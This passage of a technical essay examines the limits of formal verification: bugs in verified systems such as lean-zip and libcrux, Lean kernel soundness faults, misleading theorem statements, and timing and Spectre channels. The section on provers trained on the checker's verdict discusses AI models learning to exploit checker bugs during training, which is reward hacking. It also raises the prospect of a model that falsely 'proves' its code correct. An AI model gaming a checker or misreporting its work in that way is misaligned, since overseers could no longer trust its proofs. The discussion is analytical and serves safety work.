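For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of roughly 550 reports, 12 concerned protocols, with at least one for each system. They warn against comparing the totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users and were too large to search by hand. In a commentary that shares the paper's title, *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed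 systems*, the blogger acolyer adds that the verified prototypes had never been through years of use in strange conditions, which is how people discover wrong assumptions about the environment. A reader of the commentary objected that ZooKeeper's protocol also had a proof, on paper.

How much it means to find no protocol bugs depends on which reports are used for comparison. Protocol bugs made up about 2% of the reports for the unverified systems. At that rate, a sample of 16 bugs would include no protocol bug about 70% of the time, so finding none would mean little. But about 70% of those reports concerned storage and management tools, which are far more elaborate in the deployed systems than in the prototypes. Among the reports about communication, recovery, logging and protocols, 12 of 58 were protocol bugs. At that rate, a sample of 11 bugs would include at least one protocol bug about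 90% of the time. Both calculations are rough, and neither is a controlled test. The long, deliberate search for protocol bugs is probably better evidence that the proofs helped.

IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems, and the researchers found no shim-layer bugs in it. They also built testing tools that examined only the trusted parts and their connections with the proved code. These tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

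### lean-zip

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, reports that the AI model Claude converted zlib to Lean with little human guidance. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and zlib is a compression library that countless programs contain. The new version is called lean-zip. Its main theorem concerns a round trip:

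```
for every byte array data and every compression level,
if data has fewer than 2^30 bytes:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, without an error
```

The limit of 2³⁰ bytes, or one gibibyte, comes from the way Claude wrote the proof, not from compression. The proof used a counter, known as fuel, that limits how many steps a computation may take, and the size limit ensured that the fuel would not run out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the size limit.

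The theorem would also be true of a compressor and decompressor that only copied their input, because it does not require the compressed data to be smaller or in a format that other programs can read. It does not cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, and an attacker would send the decompressor such a file. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is that it passed zlib's existing tests.

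*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the fuzzing would not learn that anyone had verified the code and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers executed the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found four inputs that caused crashes, and two underlying bugs.

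One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which extracts files from ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the compressed size of each file, and the parser passed this size to a function that reads data without first checking that the archive was that large. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. The parser had no theorems at all, but kirancodes had mistakenly included it in the experiment, which was meant to use only verified code.

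The other bug was in the Lean runtime, which is written in C++ and allocates memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, it requests 24 + n bytes of memory, because each array has a 24-byte header. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps round at 2⁶⁴. If the header of a ZIP archive gives the largest possible size, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is:

```
24 + n            =  2^64 + 23
after wrapping    =  23 bytes
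```

The runtime reserved 23 bytes, less than the array header needs, and then asked the operating system to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into this space. Anything it read overwrote memory that belonged to something else. The arithmetic mistake is the same as in Bentley's binary search, but it was in the runtime, where no proof about lean-zip could have detected it. It affected all versions of Lean 4 at the time, and a five-line Lean program unrelated to compression could trigger it. Lean's developers had a fix pending when kirancodes wrote. A size check in lean-zip's parser would have prevented both crashes in lean-zip, but other programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug.

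The fuzzers found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code itself. The proofs only partly explain this, since Lean's language rules prevent most such errors even in programs without theorems. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. The fuzzing mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, so it is weak evidence that the compressor produces the right output. The round-trip theorem is much stronger evidence of that.

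### HACL* and the dispute over libcrux

HACL* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote mostly in F*, a programming language for verified software. Their tools translate the proved code into C and assembly, which Firefox and Linux use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the library's bugs from 2017 to 2026. About 245,000 lines of verified F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and the library also includes 1,800 lines of unproved C stubs. In those nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, such as in handling byte order on platforms the project did not test.

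The stubs amount to little more than 1% of the generated code, so by this account they had far more bugs per line than the rest. But Bhargavan does not say how many bugs there were, and his account is not an independent audit because he was closely involved in the project.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan also co-founded Cryspen, which develops the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust that contains code from HACL* and newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Hpke-rs encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's current texts call Cryspen "CE Labs".

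Kobeissi submitted the paper on 5 February 2026. In a post on 12 February, Bhargavan stated that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied the same day by reporting three errors in specifications and proofs. The paper reached its count of thirteen in a later revision, and the latest revision is dated 25 June, so Bhargavan was not responding to the current version.

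#### The unproved code

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes several of the nine bugs in unproved code. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux turned the same secret seed into different keys on different machines. On processors without special instructions for the SHA-3 hash function, the library used a fallback routine that passed the wrong arguments. Bhargavan acknowledged that he had introduced the bug, in code that never ran on the machines he used for testing.

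In hpke-rs, the bug was in a message counter. Each message encrypted under the same key needs a different number, and the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi exploited repeated ones. The standard allows almost 2⁹⁶ messages, but hpke-rs stored the counter in 32 bits and compared it with a limit that a 32-bit number can never reach. After 4,294,967,296 messages, a test build would stop with an error, while a release build would start again from zero and reuse the old numbers. At 1,000 messages a second, reaching that point with one key would take about 50 days, so few applications are likely to have been at risk.

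Another bug lay exactly on the boundary. The proved decryption routine correctly reported an error when someone had tampered with a message, but the unproved wrapper around it crashed the program instead of passing the error on. Anyone who could send a single malformed message could therefore stop the program. The correct line of code was already in the file, but a programmer had commented it out.

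The thirteen findings vary in seriousness. One reduces the number of possible signing keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to try. Another, according to Kobeissi's paper, caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging service Signal.

#### The specifications and proofs

ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later decompresses them by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding. To round to the nearest whole number, a programmer adds half the divisor before an integer division, which here means adding 2ᵈ⁻¹. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) shows that the specification always added 1,664 instead. That is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and someone had evidently copied it. With d = 1 and an input of 1:

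```
specification:  (3329 + 1664) / 2, rounded down  =  2496
standard:       (3329 + 1) / 2                   =  1665
```

The specification and the standard disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that matter, not all five as Symbolic Software says. For d = 11, the error is smaller than the divisor, and by the same arithmetic the two disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs. The specification had been wrong since its first version in August 2024.

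Another part of the specification left out a conversion. ML-KEM uses the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to multiply polynomials quickly. The product has to go through the inverse transform before it is added to an ordinary polynomial. One formula in the specification of encryption omitted this step, although a similar formula two lines earlier included it.

In both cases, the Rust code was correct and did not match the wrong definition, so a sound checker would have rejected any proof that it did. Trying to complete the proof would therefore have exposed the errors. Symbolic Software is wrong to argue that a completed proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. The errors survived because the build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking them.

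The third error was a false lemma about a routine that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. The lemma stated that each result fits into a single bit, apparently because a developer had copied it from the routine for 1-bit numbers. The module was slow to verify, so the build accepted it unchecked by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that turned the check on. The project's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave a weaker status.

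This conflicts with Bhargavan's post, which says the project accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. His statement about bugs is easier to defend, because none of these three errors is a bug in the verified code if that means the Rust code people run. But someone who read "fully verified" in the documentation would reasonably have thought that F* had checked the proof. Bhargavan also wrote that libcrux was still a pre-release library, that only some of its modules had proofs, and that Cryspen was revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

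The tools that translate the Rust code into F* are also part of the trusted base. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* examines Hax, the translator that Cryspen uses for its newer algorithms. Hax represents Rust's addition as an operation that stops on overflow. This matches a test build, but in a release build the sum silently wraps. The F* library that accompanies Hax does not define what rotating the bits of a number does. F* therefore cannot distinguish a cipher that rotates by 16 bits from one that rotates by 15, although ordinary test data would reveal the difference. Symbolic Software wrote its examples to demonstrate such gaps and did not find them as bugs in libcrux. It also found that Hax led to genuine proofs for simple loops with a fixed range.

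Kobeissi derives five types of boundary failure from his thirteen cases, along with a short procedure for auditing other projects. He found the same five types in the verified cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS). He reports that the two projects handle these failures differently, varying in how systematically they document what they have proved, whether their automated builds run the proofs, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. Because both projects had the same types of failure, the failures probably result from the method rather than from one team's carelessness.

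Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Symbolic Software sells audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. But the code and specifications are public, so readers can check the technical claims. Cryspen had filed its own security advisories by 25 March, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed, according to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, which openly takes his side. The post also quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

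### Comparing the studies

In all four investigations, most of the bugs that could affect users were in unproved code or in the runtime. The errors on the proved side were mainly in specifications, axioms and proofs that nobody had run. None of the investigations found a function that returned a wrong result even though a checker had accepted a proof of the right property for it. Verdi's stack overflow comes closest, but that function crashed before returning anything.

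The search methods partly explain this pattern. Fuzzers detect crashes, and Csmith detects cases where compilers produce programs that give different results. Neither would detect a program that correctly implements a wrong specification, unless another program gets the same case right. People found the specification errors in IronFleet and libcrux by reading, and how many they find this way depends on how long they read and what they already suspect. Kobeissi was looking for failures at the boundary, so the nine-to-four ratio does not estimate how errors are distributed in verified libraries generally.

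It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to the proofs. Code that handles files, networks and unusual processors is prone to bugs in unverified systems too, and teams willing to spend years on proofs may write more careful code anyway. To separate these effects, researchers would need to search equally hard for bugs in two versions of the same system, one with proofs and one without, which none of these studies did.

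De Moura expects AI to make proofs so easy to produce that developers can rebuild the critical software stack layer by layer, with verified components that fit together by construction. This would turn much of today's unproved code into proved code, as happened with part of CompCert's front end after the Csmith tests. More proofs would not have helped Chapar if they had still assumed that the network never loses or repeats a packet.

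## Errors in proof checkers and misleading proofs

Fonseca and colleagues found faults in the tools around three verified systems, but none in the code that decides whether a proof is valid. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, that code is the proof kernel, which the designers keep small because it is the only part that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid.

A user states a theorem and then runs tactics, which are programs that search for a proof. A language model can choose the tactics instead. The search produces a term, a complete record of the argument in a simple formal language, and the kernel checks the term against the rules of the logic. This term proves that "A and B" implies "B and A":

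```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of an implication is a function that turns a proof of one statement into a proof of the other. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" therefore takes a pair `h`, in which `h.1` proves A and `h.2` proves B, and returns `⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. If a faulty tactic produced `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the kernel would reject it, because the first component has to prove B.

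Kernels do reject faulty proofs in practice. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, the tactic `grind` could treat two ways of writing the same number as different numbers, and in one case it built a proof that the kernel rejected. The bug wasted someone's time but did not produce a false theorem.

A fault in the kernel is more serious. Logicians use False as the name of a statement that has no proof, and anything follows from it:

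```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

If the kernel accepts a single proof of False, a user can derive from it a proof of any statement P, and another of its negation. P could be a famous conjecture or the claim that a program never reveals its key. Proofs that don't rely on the fault are still valid, and their owners can confirm this by rechecking them with the repaired kernel. Until then, nobody can conclude that a theorem is true just because the kernel accepted a proof they haven't read.

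### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof in Lean. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the kernel bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, as quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

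The fault concerned nested types. A Lean user defines a type by listing the ways to construct its values. For example, a tree could be either a leaf or a node that contains a box with another tree in it. The tree type then occurs inside the box type, so the kernel makes its own copy of the box type for trees. In simplified form:

```
type Box(A, tag)
    make : A -> Box(A, tag)          no constructor uses tag

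type Tree
    leaf : Tree
    node : Box(Tree, junk) -> Tree

the kernel's copy
    make : Tree -> TreeBox           junk has disappeared
```

The kernel checked only the copy, which no longer contained `junk`. An expression that broke the typing rules could therefore get into an accepted definition, and a proof could exploit it to derive False. Ordinary source code could not trigger this, because Lean's front end checks the expression first. The attack needed a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

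Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated fault. An expression that extracts a field from a record also names the record's type, and nanoda did not check the name. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a test for the Lean fault, puts a malformed extraction of this kind in the position that Lean did not check. The Collatz proof used an expression there that the old version of nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

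Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both faults were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its code for handling such types was ported from Lean.

### Other kernel faults of 2026

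In an experiment by Stérin, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, three in unofficial Lean checkers and none in Lean's official kernel. The model did not get equal expert help with the two systems, so these counts are weak evidence of which kernel is sounder. They also understate the number of faults in Lean's kernel, where people using newer models found several between July and September.

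Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a fault in Lean's kernel. The kernel had failed to check one kind of definition for leftover variables, which stand for hypotheses in an unfinished proof and should not appear in a finished definition. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, this mattered little in practice because only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 acknowledge that the Collatz fault did.

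In September, Lean's developers fixed three more routes to a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models. One of them broke the protection around proof irrelevance, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. Consider the statement "there is a whole number". One proof p gives 0 as its example, and another proof q gives 1. If a user could extract the example from a proof, a contradiction would follow:

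```
p = q                          two proofs of one statement
example(p) = example(q)        the same function applied to equals
0 = 1
```

The kernel therefore has to prevent users from extracting data from proofs. Before an extraction, it checked whether the value was a proof. When it could not determine this for certain malformed inputs, it treated the value as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, nanoda also accepted the resulting bogus proof.

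Another route went through the runtime, the same C++ code whose size calculation overflowed in lean-zip. The runtime stores each object's reference count in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could make the count wrap around, and the kernel would keep using memory that the runtime had already freed.

These are the faults that a hostile proof could exploit even if somebody checked it separately from the code that built it:

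| Fault in Lean | Fixed | What nanoda did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked expression in a nested type (Collatz) | July | Current version rejects the Collatz proof; a week-old version accepted it |
| Some expressions for the level of propositions not recognised | August | Protects users, according to Lean |
| Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | September | Rejected both known exploits |
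| Data extracted from a proof | September | Accepted the bogus proof |
| Reference counter wraps round | September | Not affected, since it does not use Lean's runtime |

Other proof assistants have also had such faults. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, another widely used system, and says more may turn up. The cluster of discoveries in one summer probably reflects new ways of searching more than a decline in the quality of Lean's code.

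### Fermat's Last Theorem by native evaluation

Some theorems can be proved by calculation. Lean's kernel can do the calculation by the rules of the logic, but this is slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the result is correct. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so the compiler and the compiled code become part of the trusted base.

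Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploits a mismatch between the logical definition of a Lean function and its compiled version. The low-level function extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large starting position, its logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that a certain slice was empty, while native evaluation proved that the same slice contained "a truly marvelous proof". Any statement can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

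The kernel correctly checked that the theorem followed from the axioms, but one of those axioms was false. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have shown the three standard ones and a fourth whose name contained `native_decide`. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within about three hours of the report and the mismatch between the two definitions within five days.

Niels Voss had described this danger more than a year earlier, in the discussion that followed Rute's proposal in *A better Lean checker* (2025). Lean contains hundreds of places where the compiler replaces a logical definition with separately written code, and Voss thought it very unlikely that all the replacements were correct. Lean lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but not these replacements.

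Since version 4.29, Lean has given each use of native evaluation its own axiom, with a name derived from the theorem. A user who wants to allow these axioms but no other extra ones can set Axiom's checking tool, *verify proof*, to accept every axiom whose name matches this naming pattern. The tool's documentation advises against this for untrusted code, because an attacker can give a false axiom a matching name.

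### Valid proofs of misleading statements

Rute needed only two lines to make Lean accept 1 + 0 = 0:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The plus sign in Lean is notation, and Lean looks up which operation it stands for. The first line makes it stand for multiplication of whole numbers, so the theorem states that 1 × 0 = 0. This is true, and the kernel was right to accept it. When Rute tried this in May 2025, the file compiled and passed a second check by the kernel, the list of axioms contained nothing unusual, and Lean printed the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

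An honest author can also prove the wrong statement, as the leftpad programs show. Reading the theorem can reveal that mistake, but not a deliberate deception hidden in a definition that may be thousands of lines away. Checking the proof with more independent kernels won't reveal the deception either, because every correct kernel will accept the proof.

Rute proposed comparing the theorem with a reference statement written by someone other than the prover. Comparator does this. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a "challenge" file with the statement and no proof, a "solution" file from the untrusted prover, and a list of permitted axioms. The plus sign still means addition in the challenge file, so the solution above would fail the comparison. The user still has to check that the challenge states the intended theorem.

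The comparison also catches a theorem that never reaches the kernel. Rute mentions a case in which proofs by a prover model from the Chinese company DeepSeek triggered a bug in Lean, and Lean did not add the theorem to its collection of checked results. The usual second check would have missed this, because it rechecks the results in the collection but does not check whether the theorem is among them. The proofs used only ordinary tactics, although people had previously thought that bypassing the kernel required suspicious metaprograms.

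### Provers trained on the checker's verdict

Proof assistants developed among users who wanted valid proofs. A mathematician who finds a proof of False reports it, and most never write anything unusual enough to produce one. The Lean guidance on validating proofs now distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which need stronger checks.

A language model in training may belong in the second group even if nobody intends any harm. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many proofs, and training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Rute points out that this needs no devious plan, because a few of the millions of attempts hit a bug by chance and the model learns to repeat them. Another participant in the same discussion, GasStationManager, observed that the checker in effect defines what the model is learning, and worried that a model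 could learn an exploit that nobody notices until the model writes software in the real world, where it could "prove" that its code does one thing while the code does another.

Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, doubted that one strict tool could serve everyone. Rechecking an entire library makes sense for a high-profile result, but it takes too long inside a training loop. He was also unsure whether the DeepSeek bug had damaged the model or only inflated its reported score. GasStationManager replied that a model that sometimes outputs invalid proofs is a worse model, and that with correct feedback it could have learned to find valid ones. The reply seems right about the incentive, but the discussion contains no measurement of how much the bug affected training.

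Because of the overhead Bailey mentions, developers are most tempted to use a fast, incomplete check during training, which is also when the model makes the most attempts to get past it. A strict check after training can reject the bad proofs, but it can't undo what the model has learned from them.

Untrusted Lean files carry a second risk because their metaprograms can do anything an ordinary program can, including tampering with the checker. According to a later version of Lean's guidance, building a malicious library without protection can compromise the computer and make any further check meaningless. It is safer to build the library in isolation, export the finished proof as plain data, and check the export elsewhere.

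### How much independent checkers help

De Moura argues for several independently written kernels, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

Using two checkers is a strong safeguard against accidental errors. If each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one bad proof in a million. But this calculation assumes that bad proofs arrive at random. Someone deliberately looking for a bad proof that both checkers accept needs only one, and can keep trying until they find it.

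The Collatz proof shows that unrelated faults can make each other easier to exploit. Lean's kernel ignored the expression in one position, so the prover could put anything there, including the one kind of expression that nanoda handled wrongly. The attack still required two separate bugs, and updating nanoda was enough to stop it. The checkers' independence made the attack harder, but by much less than a factor of a thousand.

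The September faults support the same conclusion. Nanoda caught both exploits of the equality fault but accepted the proof that extracted data from a proof. Lean4lean is believed not to have the data-extraction fault, although it shared the Collatz one. Programmers who implement the same logic can overlook the same unusual case, even when they work in different languages. A useful collection of checkers therefore needs different designs as well as separate authors, and current versions of every checker.

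Developers can also test each checker for mistakes previously found in others. The Lean Kernel Arena runs each checker on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. This can catch a known fault in another checker, but it can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of.

Another approach is to verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a checker written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, and the work on its proofs exposed one soundness bug. The proofs were incomplete, so they did not rule out the fault the checker had inherited from Lean. Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*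 (2026). Those proofs also have to be checked. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so some trust in the logic has to come from outside it.

These methods had their largest test so far on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude's help, and its 17 million lines of Lean are far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof.

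Their checks address each of the problems above. To rule out a misleading statement, they wrote a file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies byte for byte, because a changed definition could have changed the theorem's meaning. He found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, which excludes native evaluation. Lean's kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche all accepted the proof, and the communities report that con-ron and several other checkers did too.

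Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. This would be a weakness if his were the only checks, but dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same exported proof. The library used Lean 4.33.1, and the September fixes appear in the notes for 4.34.0. Unless the developers had added those fixes to 4.33.1, its kernel could still have accepted a proof built to exploit one of the three faults. The other checkers' results are therefore stronger evidence here than the official kernel's. A false proof would have had to pass all of the checkers, including two with correctness proofs, which is much harder than what Kumar's proof did in July.

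## Timing and other information channels outside the model

A theorem about a program needs a correct statement and a sound checker, as a theorem about prime numbers does. Unlike the theorem about primes, it also needs a formal model that includes everything relevant to the property, and such models often leave out time.

Suppose a server holds a secret 16-byte token and compares each guess with it:

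```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if guess[i] != secret[i]:  return false
return true
```

The specification requires the routine to return `true` exactly when the guess equals the secret, and a short proof shows that it does. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tokens, so an attacker who learns only whether each guess is right has no realistic chance of finding the token.

If a server checks a 16-byte secret with a loop that stops at the first wrong byte, the loop runs longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who can time the loop starts with 256 guesses that differ only in their first byte. The loop continues past its first round for only one of them, the guess with the correct first byte. The attacker keeps that byte, tries the 256 values of the second, and so on. The last byte needs no timing, because the server accepts the right value. The whole search takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

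One round of the loop takes only nanoseconds, so a real attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out other delays. With 10,000 repetitions per guess, the attack takes about 41 million requests, still far fewer than 2¹²⁸.

The usual repair is to look at all 16 bytes every time:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (guess[i] XOR secret[i])
return (diff == 0)
```

The exclusive-or of two bytes is 0 exactly when they are equal, so `diff` stays 0 only if every byte matches. Both routines meet the same specification, so both the safe one and the unsafe one can be proved functionally correct.

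### Comparing two runs

The property that the first routine lacks is a form of noninterference, which means that changing secret inputs changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see in the model. A single run can show that a sorting program has failed to sort, but a single run can't show a violation of noninterference. The definition compares two runs that have the same public input x and different secrets s₁ and s₂:

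for all x, s₁, s₂:   obs(x, s₁) = obs(x, s₂)

Here obs stands for everything the observer sees during a run. The condition is slightly too strict for a token check, which has to reveal whether the guess was right. The usual solution is to compare only pairs of secrets that give the same permitted answer.

Suppose the guess is sixteen zero bytes, and the token starts with the byte 7 in one run and with 0 and then 7 in the other. The server rejects the guess both times. If obs contains only the server's answer, the two runs look identical, and the routine that stops early satisfies noninterference. If obs also contains the number of rounds, the runs differ, because the loop stops after one round in the first and after two in the second. The definition of obs therefore determines whether the theorem covers the timing attack.

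### The refinement problem

People who verify large systems usually prove security for a simpler abstract specification rather than directly for the code. They then prove that the code refines the specification, meaning that the code can only do what the specification allows. This works for properties of single runs. For example, if the specification allows only sorted outputs, the code can produce only sorted outputs.

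Refinement doesn't always preserve noninterference. Suppose a specification allows a function to output either bit, and a programmer implements it by outputting the secret bit:

| | Possible outputs if the secret is 0 | Possible outputs if the secret is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Implementation | 0 | 1 |

If a specification allows the same set of outputs for either of two secrets, an observer who sees an output learns nothing about the secret. An implementation that returns a different one of those outputs for each secret is a correct refinement, but it reveals the secret completely. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) give a more realistic example in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. If the specification of a random-number generator requires only that it return some integer, code that returns the value of a secret variable is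 a valid implementation.

One solution is to remove from the specification every choice whose result a user could see. The code then has only one visible behaviour to implement, so it can't use a secret to choose between several. But the specification must now include many details that its authors had left out to keep it simple.

### seL4's information-flow proof

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented in *seL4* what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for a general-purpose operating-system kernel. It applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implement seL4. Whoever configures the system divides the programs into partitions and decides which may send information to which others. The proof assumes that all the programs are malicious and cooperate to get around this policy.

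The theorem compares two states of the whole system that agree on the contents of a partition p, the contents of every partition allowed to send information to p, and the state of the scheduler, which chooses the partition to run. Everything else may differ. If the system takes the same number of steps from each state, p's contents, including its memory and the kernel's records about it, must be the same at the end.

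Within the model, this rules out storage channels, in which one program changes a stored value that another can read or infer. The model includes the memory that programs can access, the processor's main registers and the kernel's own data structures.

Murray and colleagues first had to solve the refinement problem by removing the visible choices from seL4's abstract specification, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. This work exposed several cases where the kernel consulted data missing from the abstract specification and let users see the result. The proof also revealed a channel in the way seL4 deletes objects. Programs refer to kernel objects through capabilities, which combine a reference with access rights, and the kernel deletes an object when its last capability disappears. A program that gave up its own capability might therefore find out whether another partition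 still had one. To prevent this, Murray and colleagues required an extra copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no program can delete it. Like the rule against delivering device interrupts, this is a condition on how people configure seL4.

The model represents time only as timer ticks, so the theorem does not cover finer timing. Murray and colleagues name timing channels that existed in seL4. For example, partitions shared the processor's caches, and a program could delay the next partition by making a system call just before its own time ran out.

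They also warned that the proof might miss some storage channels. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, the kernel might fail to clear them when it switched partitions, and the theorem could still hold. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month of this warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on ARMv6, a processor architecture that the proof already covered.

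ARMv6 processors have an exclusive monitor, which helps programs update shared memory safely. A special load instruction sets the monitor, and a matching store instruction succeeds only if the monitor is still set. The kernel did not clear the monitor when it switched threads, so the first thread could set it or leave it alone, and the second could try a store to find out which. In principle, this passes one bit at each switch. The formal model did not include the monitor because the kernel never used it.

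The discovery led the researchers to use proof to look for similar omissions. They proved confidentiality properties over an existing formal model of the ARM instruction set, which other researchers had tested against real processors. This finds forgotten registers more reliably than reading the model does, but it can't find anything that the instruction-set model also leaves out. seL4's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the assumption that the hardware model captures all relevant information channels, and adds: "We know this not to be the case."

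### Spectre and the processor model

ARM's description of its instructions includes the exclusive monitor, but processors also contain microarchitectural state, which manufacturers deliberately leave out of such descriptions so they can redesign it without breaking software. This state affects how fast a program runs but not its results.

The most familiar example is the cache, which holds copies of recently used memory close to the processor so that they can be read faster. In an attack called prime-and-probe, the attacker's program fills the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then measures how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means that the victim has displaced the attacker's data from that part of the cache, which reveals roughly which addresses the victim used.

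Murray and van Oorschot use this line of C to show how a proof about caches can mislead:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }
```

Suppose a line of code reads `a[i]` into `r` only if `i` is within the bounds of the array `a`, and someone wants to prove that the line affects only the parts of the cache that can hold `i`, `r` and `a`. The proof is easy in a model that executes one instruction after another, because the program never reads `a[i]` when `i` is too large. But modern processors don't wait for the result of the bounds check. They predict it from earlier runs and start executing the code that would follow. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the new value of `r`, but whatever it has loaded into the cache stays there. The Spectre attack, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits this behavior.

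A typical attack needs the victim's code to use `r` in a second memory access, such as `b[64 * r]`, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid values of `i`, so that the processor comes to predict that the comparison will succeed.
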